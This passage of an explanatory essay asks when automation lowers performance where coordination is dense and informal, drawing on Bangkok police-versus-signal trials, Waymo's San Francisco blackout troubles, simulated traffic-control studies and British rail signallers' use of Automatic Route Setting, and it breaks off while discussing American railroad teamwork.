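# Where Automation Lowers Performance: Work That Depends on Dense, Informal Coordination

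## What does it mean for automation to lower performance?

Automation is the use of a machine or program to do work or make decisions that a person did before. It works well on a driverless metro line, where trains run on their own track, separated from other traffic, and one control system has every train's position and decides when each may go. At a jammed crossroads, people coordinate more informally. In December 2025, a power cut darkened so many traffic lights in San Francisco that police officers had to direct traffic by hand, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) by Waymo, whose driverless taxis were on the same streets. An officer doing this watches the queues on every side, holds one lane back for an ambulance, and notices the driver who is about to go too soon, directing them all with gestures and looks. The drivers watch the officer and one another, and adjust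 in turn.

Contrasts like this one underlie the claim that automation can lower performance where coordination is dense and informal. Coordination means managing how the actions of one person or machine depend on those of others. It is dense when many actions affect one another within a short time and with little slack. It is informal when it relies on adjustments that no rule, message format or database prescribes, such as overhearing, gestures, favours and local knowledge.

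The claim is about both a result and its cause, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other. In GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, a few port officials and operators said that remotely run cranes may have to stop in fog that a person in the cab could still see through. Automation lowers performance in this case because the cameras can't see well enough, not because it disrupts coordination.

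### Three comparisons

Reports that automation made something better or worse are based on at least three different comparisons, which are easy to confuse.

One comparison is between automation alone and people alone. A clean test would be to run a crossroads for a week with only traffic signals and for another week with only officers. Such tests are hard to arrange, mainly because most working systems still involve people. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, counted 53 container terminals with some automation in 2021, none of them fully automated, as Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) reported. Some "automated" cranes still need a person to guide the container over the last few inches.

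Human-factors researchers more often compare people who have automation with people who do not. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson asked six experienced London railway signallers, who set routes for trains, to work the same half-hour on a training simulator in three ways: setting every route themselves, using fixed automatic paths, and using software that sets routes from the timetable. Measured against the timetable, they scored about 75, 82 and 85 per cent respectively, so they did better with the software. This does not show how the software would perform alone, and Balfe and colleagues note that signallers cannot rely on it to decide correctly during disruption. The baseline (the arrangement one compares a system with) also included some automation, because an interlocking, a safety mechanism that blocks conflicting routes, operated even in the manual runs.

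Performance can also be measured by comparing a whole service before and after a change. This comparison includes the effects of everything that changed, including staffing, training and demand. For example, GAO reported that the Port of Virginia estimates its automated gates and truck reservation system helped cut emissions by at least 20% between 2017 and 2022. Because the port introduced both, no one can tell from that figure how much the gates alone contributed.

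These comparisons inform different decisions. Whether to remove staff from a control room depends on what the automation can do alone. Whether to buy the software depends on what staff can do with it, and whether the money was well spent depends on how the whole service performs. Good results from people using a tool are weak evidence that the tool would work well without them. A service may also get worse because its launch was botched, even if the software is good.

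### How the measure can reverse the verdict

Even once the comparison is settled, whether automation lowers performance depends on what is measured. One port terminal operator told GAO that the terminal used to have two or three injuries a month, and that some past injuries had been fatal. In the months after it adopted automated gantry cranes, it had none. Two terminal operators said that their automated equipment was still slower and less productive than conventional equipment after several years, which they had not expected. The same crane could therefore improve safety while lowering throughput (the amount of work done in a given time).

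GAO acknowledges that its evidence is thin. It found too few studies to support broad conclusions and relied on interviews with 34 ports, operators, vendors, unions and others. But its finding on throughput is consistent with other research. The International Transport Forum found automated ports "generally not more productive" than conventional ones. According to ECTRI's *New CENIT report on Automated Container Terminals*, a study by CENIT, a Spanish transport research centre, found that research and industry data point to reduced productivity, though CENIT expects better technology to change this.

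Judging automation by cost can lead to yet another conclusion. Some US ports and operators thought automated cargo equipment might take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it would be near the end of its working life.

Average scores can also hide changes in consistency. In the signalling experiment, the fixed automatic paths raised the mean score over manual work, but they also slightly increased the spread of the signallers' scores, from a standard deviation of 4.0 points to 5.0. With the timetable software, the spread fell to 1.9. For a railway that has to publish a timetable, that consistency may matter more than the last three points of the mean. The signallers always rated their workload lowest with the timetable software, but that rating also rose the most when the researchers closed a platform. On a nine-point scale, it went from 1.8 to 3.7, compared with a rise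 from 4.4 to 5.5 in the manual runs. The workload ratings therefore favour the software more strongly in normal operation than during a disruption.

### What makes coordination dense, and what makes it informal

In 1967 the organization theorist James Thompson divided the ways tasks depend on one another into three types. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) uses these types to describe "organizational task difficulty", the difficulty that comes from dependence on other people, information and authority.

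In *pooled* interdependence, people work largely separately and their work adds up to a common result. At a potluck, for example, each guest brings a dish. If one dish burns, there is less to eat, but no other cook has to do anything differently. In *sequential* interdependence, one person's output is the next person's input, as when one washes the dishes and another dries. In *reciprocal* interdependence, each person's output is an input to the others, so all must keep adjusting as they work. When two people carry a sofa down a winding staircase, every step one takes changes where the other can step.

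Thompson treated the forms as cumulative, so reciprocal work also involves pooled and sequential interdependence. Standard rules are mostly enough for a potluck, and dishwashing needs a well-timed hand-off, but two people carrying a sofa must continuously adjust to each other. A hundred potluck guests are easier to organize than those two people because, as Barres and colleagues point out, many actors may need little coordination if their activities are largely independent.

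This scheme leaves out time, which matters when coordination is dense. The people carrying the sofa can put it down and talk, but five people who share one bathroom and have to leave the house in the twenty minutes before school don't have time to. Any delay immediately holds up someone else.

A neighbour who takes in your parcel because he saw you leave for work is coordinating informally, whereas booking a delivery slot online is formal coordination. Professional settings mix the two. Suchman's *Centres of coordination* describes control rooms where staff send people and equipment across distances, sometimes by a set timetable and sometimes in rapid response to events. The timetable is formal, but much of the response can be informal. A traffic officer's wave at a crossroads is also informal, and machines still have trouble responding to it. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports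 that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled crossroads.

Gestures and hints work only between people who have *common ground*, meaning what they know, and know that the others know, about the situation and each other's plans. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, give the example of two pianists playing a Mozart duet. The pianists need a great deal of shared information even to begin playing the same piece and matching their entrances, loudness and tempo. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, emphasize that each participant must be able to predict the others. When one participant is a machine, prediction can fail in both directions, because the machine may misread the people around it and they may be unable to tell what it will do next.

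In a *closed* setting, an automated system senses and controls nearly everything that matters, as a washing machine does once its door is locked. A family kitchen is an *open* setting, because children wander in and other people use up ingredients the cook needs. Balfe and colleagues observe that automation has so far succeeded most in what they call closed-loop systems, such as manufacturing, and they class rail signalling as open. (Control engineers use "closed loop" differently, for feedback from a system's output to its input.) Niels Brandenburger, a human-factors researcher at the German Aerospace Center, makes a similar point about main-line trains in the European Union Agency for Railways' *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation*. He expects automation to outperform drivers in routine running, but expects trouble with bad weather, faults that are hard to diagnose,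 and sports fans who force the doors.

Work settings vary in how open they are, and engineers can make them less open. One person told GAO that ports which move containers from ship to ship are easier to automate than ports which transfer them to inland transport, because the operations are less complex. Fences and platform doors similarly make a metro less open. When automation improves performance in such a setting, some of the improvement comes from the barriers.

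Automation can lower performance in this kind of work because a machine acts on what it senses and the messages it receives, and informal adjustments may reach it by neither route. If the work is reciprocal, others then have to adjust to the machine's mistake, and if the work is also dense, they have no slack to do so. This problem depends on the coordination being informal. A single program that moves every vehicle in a fenced yard faces plenty of reciprocal interdependence, but it already has every vehicle's plan, so it doesn't need informal signals such as glances.

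### Why a small loss matters more near saturation

Density also has an effect that needs no gestures at all, and a standard model of a queue is enough to show it. Jobs arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one server deals with them in order at an average rate μ, its capacity. A newcomer finds, on average, L jobs already there. It must wait for those and then for its own service, each taking 1/μ on average, so its mean time in the system is W = (L + 1)/μ. In the long run L = λW, because jobs come in at rate λ and each stays for W. Putting the two together gives:

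W = 1/(μ − λ)

Everything depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals. Set the normal capacity at 1, so that the unit of time is what the server needs for an average job, and let capacity fall or rise by 4%:

| Arrivals | Capacity 0.96 | Capacity 1 | Capacity 1.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 20 | about 11 |
| 0.5 | about 2.2 | 2 | about 1.9 |

Near saturation, when demand is close to or above what the server can handle, a 4% loss of capacity makes the mean time in the system five times as long. At half load, hardly anyone would notice the same loss. A system could therefore pass a trial on a quiet Sunday and fail on a busy Monday morning. Measuring throughput would also miss the problem, because as long as capacity stays above arrivals, the server still completes 0.95 jobs per unit of time even as delay rises fivefold.

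In the right-hand column, a machine that adds 4% to capacity cuts the time from 20 to about 11, so busy settings magnify automation's gains as well as its losses. The model doesn't include coordination, so it shows the effect of a small loss of capacity but not why a machine would cause one.

The figure of 100 is not a forecast for any real junction, because the formula assumes independent random arrivals, exponentially distributed service times, one server, and customers who never give up. Waits would be shorter if arrivals were steadier and longer if they were burstier. The formula also gives a long-run average, and a queue this close to saturation takes thousands of service times to settle, so a rush hour may well end first.

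### Which part of the work the machine takes

"Automation" can cover very different shares of a job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A machine may do each fully, partly or not at all. A car's satellite navigation gathers traffic reports, works out journey times and proposes a route, but the driver makes the final choice and steers. In the signalling experiment, all three arrangements gathered information to the same degree. The timetable software differed mostly in that it also analysed and decided.

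During the San Francisco blackout, the trouble arose where Waymo's robotaxis handed one function to people. The cars gathered information, analysed it and drove by themselves, and they were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and because the power cut affected so many signals at once, the requests spiked. A backlog built up, and Waymo acknowledges that the delays sometimes added to the congestion. At a city hearing in 2026, the company said the surge had also slowed answers on its hotline for emergency crews, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold in one case.

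On an ordinary day the cars' dependence on one another looks like what Wagner and Hollenbeck, two scholars of organizational behaviour, call pooled, meaning that people draw on a shared source and have little else in common. The cars shared a remote staff, and once the staff had more requests than they could handle, each car's request made the others wait longer. On the street the dependence became reciprocal, with some robotaxis blocking others. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam could mean freeing particular cars before others, which may be difficult for an operator that treats each car as independent. Waymo's remedy was to send the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively, which shifts more decisions from the staff to the cars.

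## Do people direct crowded road junctions better than automatic signals?

An officer who directs traffic at a crossroads during a power cut replaces signals that have failed. Comparing officers with working signals is harder, partly because only some automatic signals respond to traffic.

Automatic signals give green to one *stage* at a time, meaning a set of movements that don't conflict, such as all traffic heading north or south. One run through the stages is a *cycle*. A fixed-time signal repeats a stored plan regardless of how much traffic arrives. To write the plan, engineers count the traffic on each approach and measure the saturation flow, which is the rate at which a waiting queue crosses the stop line on green. They then divide the cycle among the stages.

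When junctions are close together, engineers also choose an *offset*, the time between the start of green at one junction and at the next. TRANSYT, a British program from the 1960s, simulates bunches of cars travelling between junctions and adjusts the greens and offsets to reduce delay. The resulting plan coordinates the junctions but is still fixed.

Traffic-responsive signals adjust to vehicles as they arrive. In *actuated* control, according to FHWA, the US highway agency, detectors trigger or extend a green light. Two British systems do more. MOVA controls single junctions and keeps recalculating whether to extend the current green. SCOOT controls small networks and makes frequent small changes to greens, cycle length and the offsets between junctions. Both get their data from inductive loops, metal detectors buried in the road. Box (2014), in *Supervised learning from human performance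 at the computationally hard problem*, notes that finding the best timings for a network of junctions is computationally intractable, so every automatic system approximates.

A detector loop in the road registers only whether there is metal above it, while an officer can see a broken-down taxi, or see that the road beyond the junction is so full that a green light would only fill the crossing with stranded cars. Officers can also improvise. In Bangkok in the 1980s, police often switched the signals to manual and chose the stages (the sets of traffic streams released together) themselves. Montgomery and May (1986), in *Control of Congestion at Highly Saturated Signalised Intersections*, describe a junction whose old controller allowed only four stages. Officers created another by holding back one stream that had a green light while directing a different stream through a red.

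### Three trials in Bangkok

Researchers from the University of Leeds compared fixed-time signal plans with police control at three places in Bangkok. The first was a single junction, two kilometres from the next signals. A trial there in November 1984 went badly because the researchers had misjudged the traffic. In March 1985 they tried again, alternating three automatic days with three police days and adjusting the plan as they went. May and Montgomery's *Control of Congestion at Highly Congested Junctions* reports that by the last pair of days, vehicles lost an average of 150 seconds under the police and 155 under the plan, a difference of about 3%.

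The police and the plan nearly tied overall, but they differed greatly in which drivers they delayed. The officers seem to have based their timings on the crowded eastern approach, which they could see from the control box and tried to keep clear. This helped drivers on that approach, largely at the expense of others. Drivers crossing from east to west lost 102 seconds under the police and 247 under the plan, while those going from west to east lost 213 seconds under the police and 95 under the plan.

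The second trial, in July 1985, covered four junctions on Rama IV Road, between 350 and 900 metres apart. The busiest carried 15,000 vehicles an hour at its peak. This time the researchers compared four days of automatic control with four days of police control the following week. They measured vehicle-hours per hour, which equals the average number of vehicles in the network. Vehicle-hours were 6% lower under automatic control, and the average speed was 6% higher. On 4 July, vehicle-hours were 21% below the police average.

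That one day accounts for most of the result. Without it, the automatic days average 2,944 vehicle-hours per hour and the police days 2,973, a gap of 1%. May and Montgomery treat 4 July as a day without serious incidents, and infer from it how well signals could do when nothing goes wrong. But the incident log in Montgomery and May's fuller account lists two breakdowns that day and a freight train that blocked an exit for about seven minutes, although the text of that account puts a seven-minute blockage on 3 July. In the signals' favour, the other automatic days included a tropical rainstorm and a first day with poorly tuned timings, while the police days had no serious incidents. The 6% may therefore understate what the signals could do, but one good day is weak evidence for 21%.

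The third trial, in April and May 1987, covered ten junctions around Bamrungmuang Road. *Control of Congestion in Highly Saturated Networks* (Quinn, Montgomery and May, 1988) compared traffic on the area's 21 most important routes. Under automatic control, vehicles covered 4.5% more distance but took 15% more time, and the average speed fell from 11.5 to 10.4 kilometres an hour.

| Trial | Junctions | Days compared | Automatic plan relative to police |
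|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | 1 | Final day of each | 3% more delay |
| July 1985 | 4 in a line | 4 automatic, 4 police | 6% less time in the network |
| April–May 1987 | 10 in a grid | 5 automatic, 4 police | 15% more time in the network, 4.5% more distance covered |

The 1985 and 1987 Bangkok trials are easy to confuse because the report on the 1987 trial also gives results from the earlier one. Box cites the 1987 trial and writes that police control outperformed the automatic system "on all measures" in all but a few scenarios. The figures of 6% and 21% in favour of automatic control appear only in that report's introduction, which summarizes the 1985 trial on Rama IV Road. The results don't conflict, because the police did worse than the automatic system on Rama IV Road but better at the site of the 1987 trial.

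Even for 1987, Box's summary is too strong. Besides the extra distance, Quinn and colleagues counted 17% fewer stationary queues at the entrances to the network under automatic control. On Rama I Road, a main approach from the east, the queue at the start of green averaged 295 metres under automatic control and 426 metres under the police. Part of that difference is expected, because the police gave the road a green about half as often. But the queue often stretched beyond the survey area, where nobody measured the delay, so the police may have saved some of the time on the surveyed routes by delaying drivers outside them.

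### Was the 1987 comparison fair?

Quinn and colleagues give several reasons the signals might have done better under other conditions. The automatic days had worse weather and more incidents, even after the researchers excluded the first and worst day. The police also released the junctions earlier in the day than the researchers had asked, so outdated timings ran until the new plan started, and traffic had already built up when measurement began. On 6 May, one of the better days, vehicles moved almost as fast as the police average while covering 10% more distance.

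The police may also have performed unusually well that week, when dozens of observers stood around the network. Average speeds on Bamrungmuang Road were 10.8 kilometres an hour that April week, compared with 8.0 in March, when the researchers made a smaller survey that the officers did not know about. School holidays also thinned the traffic in April, so the officers' effort may explain only part of the difference. It is fairer to compare March with late May, when the schools had reopened and the automatic plan had been running for weeks. Traffic on Bamrungmuang Road then averaged 9.6 kilometres an hour under the signals, faster than under the police in March. On nearby Plupplachai Road, the average was 5.4 in both periods.

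People also intervened when the signals were automatic. On Rama IV Road, the researchers adjusted the plan 18 times in five days, and a traffic engineer once returned to manual control for 12 minutes because drivers were entering a blocked junction against the red. In 1987 the police kept control of one of the ten junctions on nearly all the "automatic" days because queues from outside the area kept blocking it. When there was an incident elsewhere, officers usually took over the signals again, although the researchers had advised them to deal with the cause and leave the timings alone. The trials therefore compared police control with a fixed plan that engineers adjusted daily and police sometimes overrode.

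The police nonetheless accepted the signals. Officers reported that on automatic days the peak was over by about 6.30 p.m., whereas they normally stayed at some junctions past 7. The plan also freed them for other work, a benefit that a comparison of travel times does not measure.

### Why the police did well in one place and not another

Montgomery and May attribute the officers' small advantage at a single junction to the randomness of traffic. Flows vary from one cycle to the next, and near saturation (as in the queue example earlier) small variations cause long delays. An officer can lengthen a green when a surge arrives, which a fixed plan can't do. The benefit can outweigh the officer's mistakes, such as leaving a green on too long.

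They argue that the advantage shifts to signals when there are several junctions, because a signal plan can coordinate them and separate officers can't. That fits Rama IV Road, where each junction belonged to a different police precinct. It fits the 1987 trial less well, because the officers there did coordinate. Quinn and colleagues point out that those officers worked within one precinct and that their control was disciplined rather than ad hoc.

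Quinn (1988), in a companion paper also titled *Control of Congestion in Highly Saturated Networks*, describes how the officers did this. When a light turns red, cars stop one behind another, so the point where traffic stops moves backwards along the road. On Bamrungmuang Road, it took about 78 seconds to travel from the busiest junction to the next one upstream. Just before it arrived, the officer at the upstream junction gave the main road a green light. Most of those cars couldn't go far, but some could still reach the free turns ahead, and the officer avoided wasting the side road's green time on a blocked exit. The next officer upstream sometimes did the same. Once traffic at the busiest junction moved again, the officers went back to alternating between the main road and the side roads.

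This is reciprocal coordination, since each officer's choice changed the traffic the others had to handle. TRANSYT's original method was poorly suited to it because the program looked for offsets that would let bunches of cars roll through successive greens, which is impossible when every car has to stop at every junction. On the first day on Rama IV Road, its timings let a queue fill a 350-metre stretch and block the junction behind. The researchers changed the offset so that the queue was moving and the junction was clear before the upstream green ended.

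The 1987 work used a modified version of TRANSYT, a signal-timing program, that let users specify which offsets would keep junctions clear. Of the arrangements Quinn tried, he thought the one that matched the officers' pattern could be the best. In the trial, vehicle-hours on the main route crossing the congested roads fell by more than 10% under the new plan, although vehicles covered slightly more distance. A program could therefore reproduce part of what the officers did, once someone had watched them and worked out the rule.

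A fixed-time plan could not reproduce everything the officers did. Their cycles at three successive junctions averaged 361, 262 and 170 seconds, whereas coordinated fixed-time signals normally share one cycle length, or use double or half of it, because otherwise the offsets drift. The officers could also respond when traffic patterns changed. Between April and June 1985, total traffic entering the Rama IV network in the late afternoon rose by only 5%, but the change on individual approaches ranged from a fall of 23% to a rise of 41%, so a plan based on April's counts was out of date before the trial began. May and Montgomery suspect that drivers were partly changing their routes in response to how the police ran the junctions.

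### How much of the officer's advantage is just a longer cycle?

Some of what officers do well needs no coordination. Mahalel, Shiftan and Gur (1991) compared a police officer with an actuated signal, a tougher baseline than Bangkok's fixed plans. The officer got more traffic through congested junctions, mainly by using long cycles.

Each change of stage wastes time, because one stream has to clear the junction before the next gets going. If a cycle lasts C seconds and its changes waste L seconds in total, the usable share of green is:

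(C − L) / C

Suppose a junction has two stages and loses 7 seconds at each change, so L is 14 seconds. In a 60-second cycle, 46 seconds are usable, or 77%. In a 180-second cycle, 166 seconds are usable, or 92%. The longer cycle gives about 20% more capacity without any change to the road.

Doubling the cycle again, to 360 seconds, raises the usable share to 96%, which adds only 4% to capacity. The formula also assumes that a queue crosses the stop line at a steady rate, but Mahalel and colleagues found that it crosses more slowly at the end of a long green than near the beginning, and May and Montgomery saw the same on several approaches in Bangkok. One reason is that cars leave the through lanes for turning lanes, so fewer go straight on, a point FHWA raises in questioning the practice of lengthening cycles. In the example, a 17% fall in flow would cancel the gain from a 180-second cycle,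 and a further 4% fall would cancel the gain from going to 360.

Bangkok's police may have made signal cycles longer than was useful. At the busiest junction in 1987, the automatic plan gave Rama I Road a green every three minutes, while the police gave it one roughly every five and a half. Yet almost the same number of vehicles left the network under both, with about half a per cent more under the signals. Long cycles therefore don't seem to explain why traffic moved faster under the police that April. The way the police timed greens around blocked junctions is a more likely explanation.

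Mahalel and colleagues argue that automatic control could also use long cycles. A responsive signal could lengthen its cycle when detectors show queues on every approach, and shorten it when the queues clear. If most of the officer's advantage comes from long cycles, it is evidence that the signal had a poor rule, not that the job needs a person.

Other comparisons also suggest that the human advantage is modest. *Police control of traffic* (Pretty, 1974) found that drivers at a Brisbane junction respected the officers' long cycles, but that the police generally performed about as well as signals. *Evaluation of manual traffic-signal control under oversaturated conditions using hardware-in-the-loop simulation* reports that people cut delay in simulated traffic more than two computer-optimized plans did, but not by a statistically significant amount.

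### A novice on a test track

Researchers at the University of Southampton had found that people playing a traffic-control game could beat the automatic signal systems MOVA and SCOOT, and wanted to test this with real cars. *30 cars, figure of 8, 1 show* (Box, Lees-Miller and colleagues, 2013) describes the resulting experiment, which the BBC commissioned for a television programme. Thirty volunteers drove 25 cars, three minibuses and two motorcycles around a one-kilometre figure of eight, with traffic lights where the loops crossed. In the last of four 15-minute runs, a novice on a gantry above the junction chose which road got the green light. Box later reported that the average delay in this run was 30% lower than in the equivalent automatic run.

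The result is weak evidence about responsive signals, because the track's MOVA computer failed during the warm-up and the lights fell back on a fixed plan. Only one run had a human controller, and it came after the drivers had practised for three runs. The drivers' behaviour also mattered a good deal. Between the first two runs, the researchers changed only the instructions, from following set routes to choosing turns at random, and the cars travelled further and spent less time standing still.

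### Training a signal on a skilled player

Box's 2014 study gave the responsive systems a proper test, though only in simulation. A person watched animated traffic from above and chose a stage every ten simulated seconds. Box then trained a small neural network to make the same choices. Its calculation was:

y = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁b))

Here b is a list of readings from the road, W₁ and W₂ are tables of adjustable weights, and y is a list of scores, one for each stage, that add up to 1. Training adjusted the weights until the stages the player had picked tended to score highly. It used 1,080 decisions for each junction, from three simulated hours of play.

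One version of the network used the same kind of loop data as MOVA and SCOOT, and another used a compressed summary of every vehicle's position and speed. Box also tested a network of the same design that had learned by trial and error, without examples of human play. The table gives the mean delay in seconds, which is the extra time a trip took compared with an empty road and no red lights.

| Controller | Information used | One junction | Three junctions |
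|---|---|---|---|
| MOVA (one junction) or SCOOT (three) | Loops | 23.95 | 49.76 |
| Network trained on the player | Loops | 21.51 | 33.31 |
| Network trained by trial and error | Positions and speeds | 23.16 | 27.20 |
| Network trained on the player | Positions and speeds | 18.34 | 25.44 |
| The player | Animated view | 16.72 | 25.4 |

With the same type of sensor, the network trained on the player produced 10% less delay than MOVA and 33% less than SCOOT. The player did better than the network, with about half the delay of SCOOT.

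These figures help show how much of the player's success came from better information and how much from better decisions. Across the three junctions, replacing SCOOT with the trained network cut the mean delay by about 16 seconds, although both used loop sensors. Giving the network vehicle positions and speeds cut the delay by another 8 seconds, matching the player. About two-thirds of the player's lead over SCOOT therefore came from decisions that a program could copy using ordinary sensors. At the single junction, better information mattered slightly more than better decisions, and the network remained slightly behind the player.

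The player could only choose stages, so gestures and local knowledge did not contribute to this result. The study shows that a person can beat a widely used automatic system by choosing better timings, without any informal coordination.

The margin may not be the same on a street. MOVA and SCOOT may operate under constraints, perhaps for safety, that Box did not know about and so did not impose on the network. The player also rested for at least half an hour after every seven and a half minutes of play, whereas Bangkok's police ran junctions for several hours a day. But Box describes the player as good but not exceptional compared with the 846 visitors to a science exhibition who completed a version of the game.

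Box suggested combining the trained network with existing systems. A conventional system such as SCOOT would be in charge, and the human-trained routines would take over in particular situations such as very heavy traffic. The network offers no guarantees in traffic unlike its training data.

The network that learned by trial and error may be a better guide to what AI signals could do, because it doesn't need a skilled person to imitate. On three junctions it came within two seconds of the player. It took 780 simulated hours of practice, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a public road, and it received perfect data about every vehicle. The Bangkok trials don't show whether such a signal would beat officers who can see a breakdown and agree among themselves how to work around it, because their signals followed fixed plans. The simulation doesn't show this either, because one player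 controlled every light.

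## Do people run busy rail junctions better than automatic route setting?

The player in Box's simulation watched three junctions from above and decided which traffic to let through next. A railway signaller's job looks similar, because signallers decide which train goes first where lines meet. They sit in a control centre, often far from the trains, and follow them on a screen that shows the tracks. They set a *route* for each train by moving the points (the sections of rail that guide it one way or the other) and clearing the signals along its path.

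Signallers also have protection that traffic officers lack. Engineers divide the track into sections, and under normal rules only one train may occupy each section. A safety system called the interlocking blocks any route that would let a second train in, so a signaller's poor choice usually causes a delay rather than a collision. Britain has had mechanical interlockings since the 1800s, and computers now do the same job.

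Suppose an express due at a junction at 10:00 is running three minutes late, a stopping train due at 10:02 is on time, and trains must pass at least two minutes apart. If the signaller keeps to the timetabled order, the express passes at 10:03 and the stopping train at 10:05, three minutes late. If the stopping train goes first, the express passes at 10:04, one minute later than it could have, and then loses perhaps another five minutes behind the slower train before it can overtake. Swapping the trains therefore adds about six minutes of delay, compared with three for keeping the order.

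Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which modern British control centres have used since the late 1980s, decides which train goes first when two need the same junction. It uses the timetable and the positions and delays of the trains in its area to set a route for each one as it arrives. Suppose an express is due to cross the junction ahead of a stopping train, but is stuck at the previous station with a door that won't close. Waiting for the express would make the stopping train eight minutes late, while letting the stopping train go first would delay the express by only about a minute. A signaller who has just heard about the door by phone can swap the trains at once. A program that has only the timetable and the trains' positions can't detect the fault until the express fails to move.

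### Six signallers and a closed platform

In the simulator experiment by Balfe and colleagues described earlier, the timetable software was automatic route setting (ARS). Signallers preset the fixed automatic paths, and every arriving train followed them until the signaller cancelled them.

The six signallers had each worked for at least five years in the London signal box whose area the simulator reproduced. The researchers wanted more participants, but the box was short of staff. The order of the three arrangements varied between signallers. In each run, the platform closed after 15 minutes of normal service, and the signaller had to send trains around it. Signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and an observer timed their activities.

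| Measure | Manual | Preset paths | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score against the timetable, whole run | 75.2% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Workload, normal running | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload, platform closed | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Seconds using the trackball, per 15 minutes | 389 | 185 | 108 |
| Seconds sitting back and watching, per 15 minutes | 22 | 236 | 365 |

The difference in score between preset paths and ARS was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers scored higher with preset paths. Preset paths, which don't choose between competing trains, gave about 70% of the improvement that ARS gave over manual work. Balfe and colleagues suggest that manual scores may have been lower because setting routes by hand takes time, not because the signallers made worse decisions. If so, the experiment mostly shows that automation saves signallers time setting routes, and is much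 weaker evidence that ARS is better at deciding the order of trains.

It is also hard to tell how well ARS handled the closed platform. The simulator gave one score for the whole half-hour, so the researchers could not separate normal running from disruption. They also did not measure how often ARS would have chosen correctly by itself, because the signallers stepped in to force the decisions they wanted, often with "reminders", electronic markers that stop any route being set over a piece of track. Reminders are meant for safety, but signallers also use them to limit what ARS can do. They spent about 14 seconds per 15 minutes placing reminders when working with ARS, compared with two or three seconds in the other arrangements.

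The workload ratings rose most steeply with ARS because the signallers had mostly been watching and suddenly had to take part. Those working manually were already routing every train, so the closure changed their work less. Human-factors researchers call automation "clumsy" when it helps most in quiet periods and least in busy ones. Even so, ARS kept setting routes in the parts of the area unaffected by the closure, and workload was still lower than in either of the other arrangements.

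Many real disruptions involve a lot of talking, but the researchers chose one that needed little, because talking adds to workload and might have hidden the effect of the automation. They also avoided situations that would test signallers' knowledge of the safety rules, since a mistake could have raised ethical problems. A specialist in the next room handled any calls the experiment required. These choices made sense for measuring workload, but they removed much of the informal coordination that is supposed to give people their advantage. The disruption also lasted only 15 minutes, whereas a signaller works for hours and delays can spread for much of that time.

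### Why signallers override ARS

For the doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (2010), Balfe also observed and interviewed signallers at their workstations. They found automatic route setting (ARS) hard to understand and predict because it showed them little about what it was doing, and they had few ways to direct it. They also found it weak during disruption. Some problems came from poor programming and planning data. Balfe concluded that ARS still reduced workload and improved performance.

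Some signallers switched automatic route setting (ARS) off. Golightly and Dadashi, in *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?*, attribute this to cases where signallers could not tell what ARS would do, or found out too late to step in. Switching it off can make matters worse if managers have given one person a larger area or a busier timetable because they expected ARS to do much of the work. The signaller then has to set all the routes by hand.

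A decision that surprises signallers may still be a good one. Modern Railways' *Meanwhile, should we rename ARS?* reports signallers' complaints that ARS does not do what they would have done, and replies that such a system should do better than a person under pressure. It also describes London Underground software that evens out the gaps between trains by making many small changes at once. Ivan Curties, an engineer at Transport for London, said it was "almost impossible for a human operator to understand what it is doing". Operators on the Jubilee line disliked seeing trains held for no apparent reason, and a second attempt, on the Central line, had problems with both the algorithms and staff acceptance. The software did work on the Victoria line.

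A plan for running trains that is best on paper may still be hard for people to carry out. At the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, near London's Paddington station, witnesses discussed how automatic route setting (ARS) could make driving there difficult by finding ingenious routes. An unfamiliar path through the many tracks outside a large station might unsettle even an experienced driver. A signaller who keeps to familiar routes may lose a little time but make the drivers' work easier.

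Sometimes people have to make the hardest decisions because of how engineers have connected the software. In late 2018, according to Modern Railways, the Thameslink route through central London was due to get a program that could spot conflicts between trains and revise the timetable. A separate program, from another company, would set the routes. But the planning program could not send the route-setting program any change that took effect within the next five minutes. Northbound trains reach Blackfriars Junction three minutes after leaving Elephant & Castle, or four minutes after leaving London Bridge. If a train stayed too long at Elephant & Castle, the planning program could detect the problem but could not send a change in time to let a London Bridge train go first. The signaller would have to notice the problem and make the change by hand.

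That is a fault in the connection between two programs, and a supplier that made both had already avoided it elsewhere. A visitor to the Thameslink control centre was astonished that signallers on such a busy service still set routes manually, without ARS. The signallers ran the junctions successfully, but that doesn't show they ran them better than ARS would have.

### Courtesies, glances and an open radio channel

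When a disruption spreads beyond one signaller's area, people manage much of it by telephone. Golightly and Dadashi describe train companies, maintenance crews, signallers and sometimes the emergency services coordinating from different places, some with conflicting priorities. These groups rarely share a single agreed plan; each has part of it and uses experience to guess what will happen next. A program that sets routes from an official timetable may therefore be following a plan that people have already abandoned.

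*Teamwork in Railroad Operations and Implications for New Technology* (Roth, Rosenhand and Multer, 2020) combined four earlier studies of American train drivers, conductors, track workers and dispatchers (who control train movements, much as British signallers do). Formal rules govern much of what these workers say over the radio, and the listener has to repeat important instructions back. But the researchers also saw workers make many helpful calls that no rule required.

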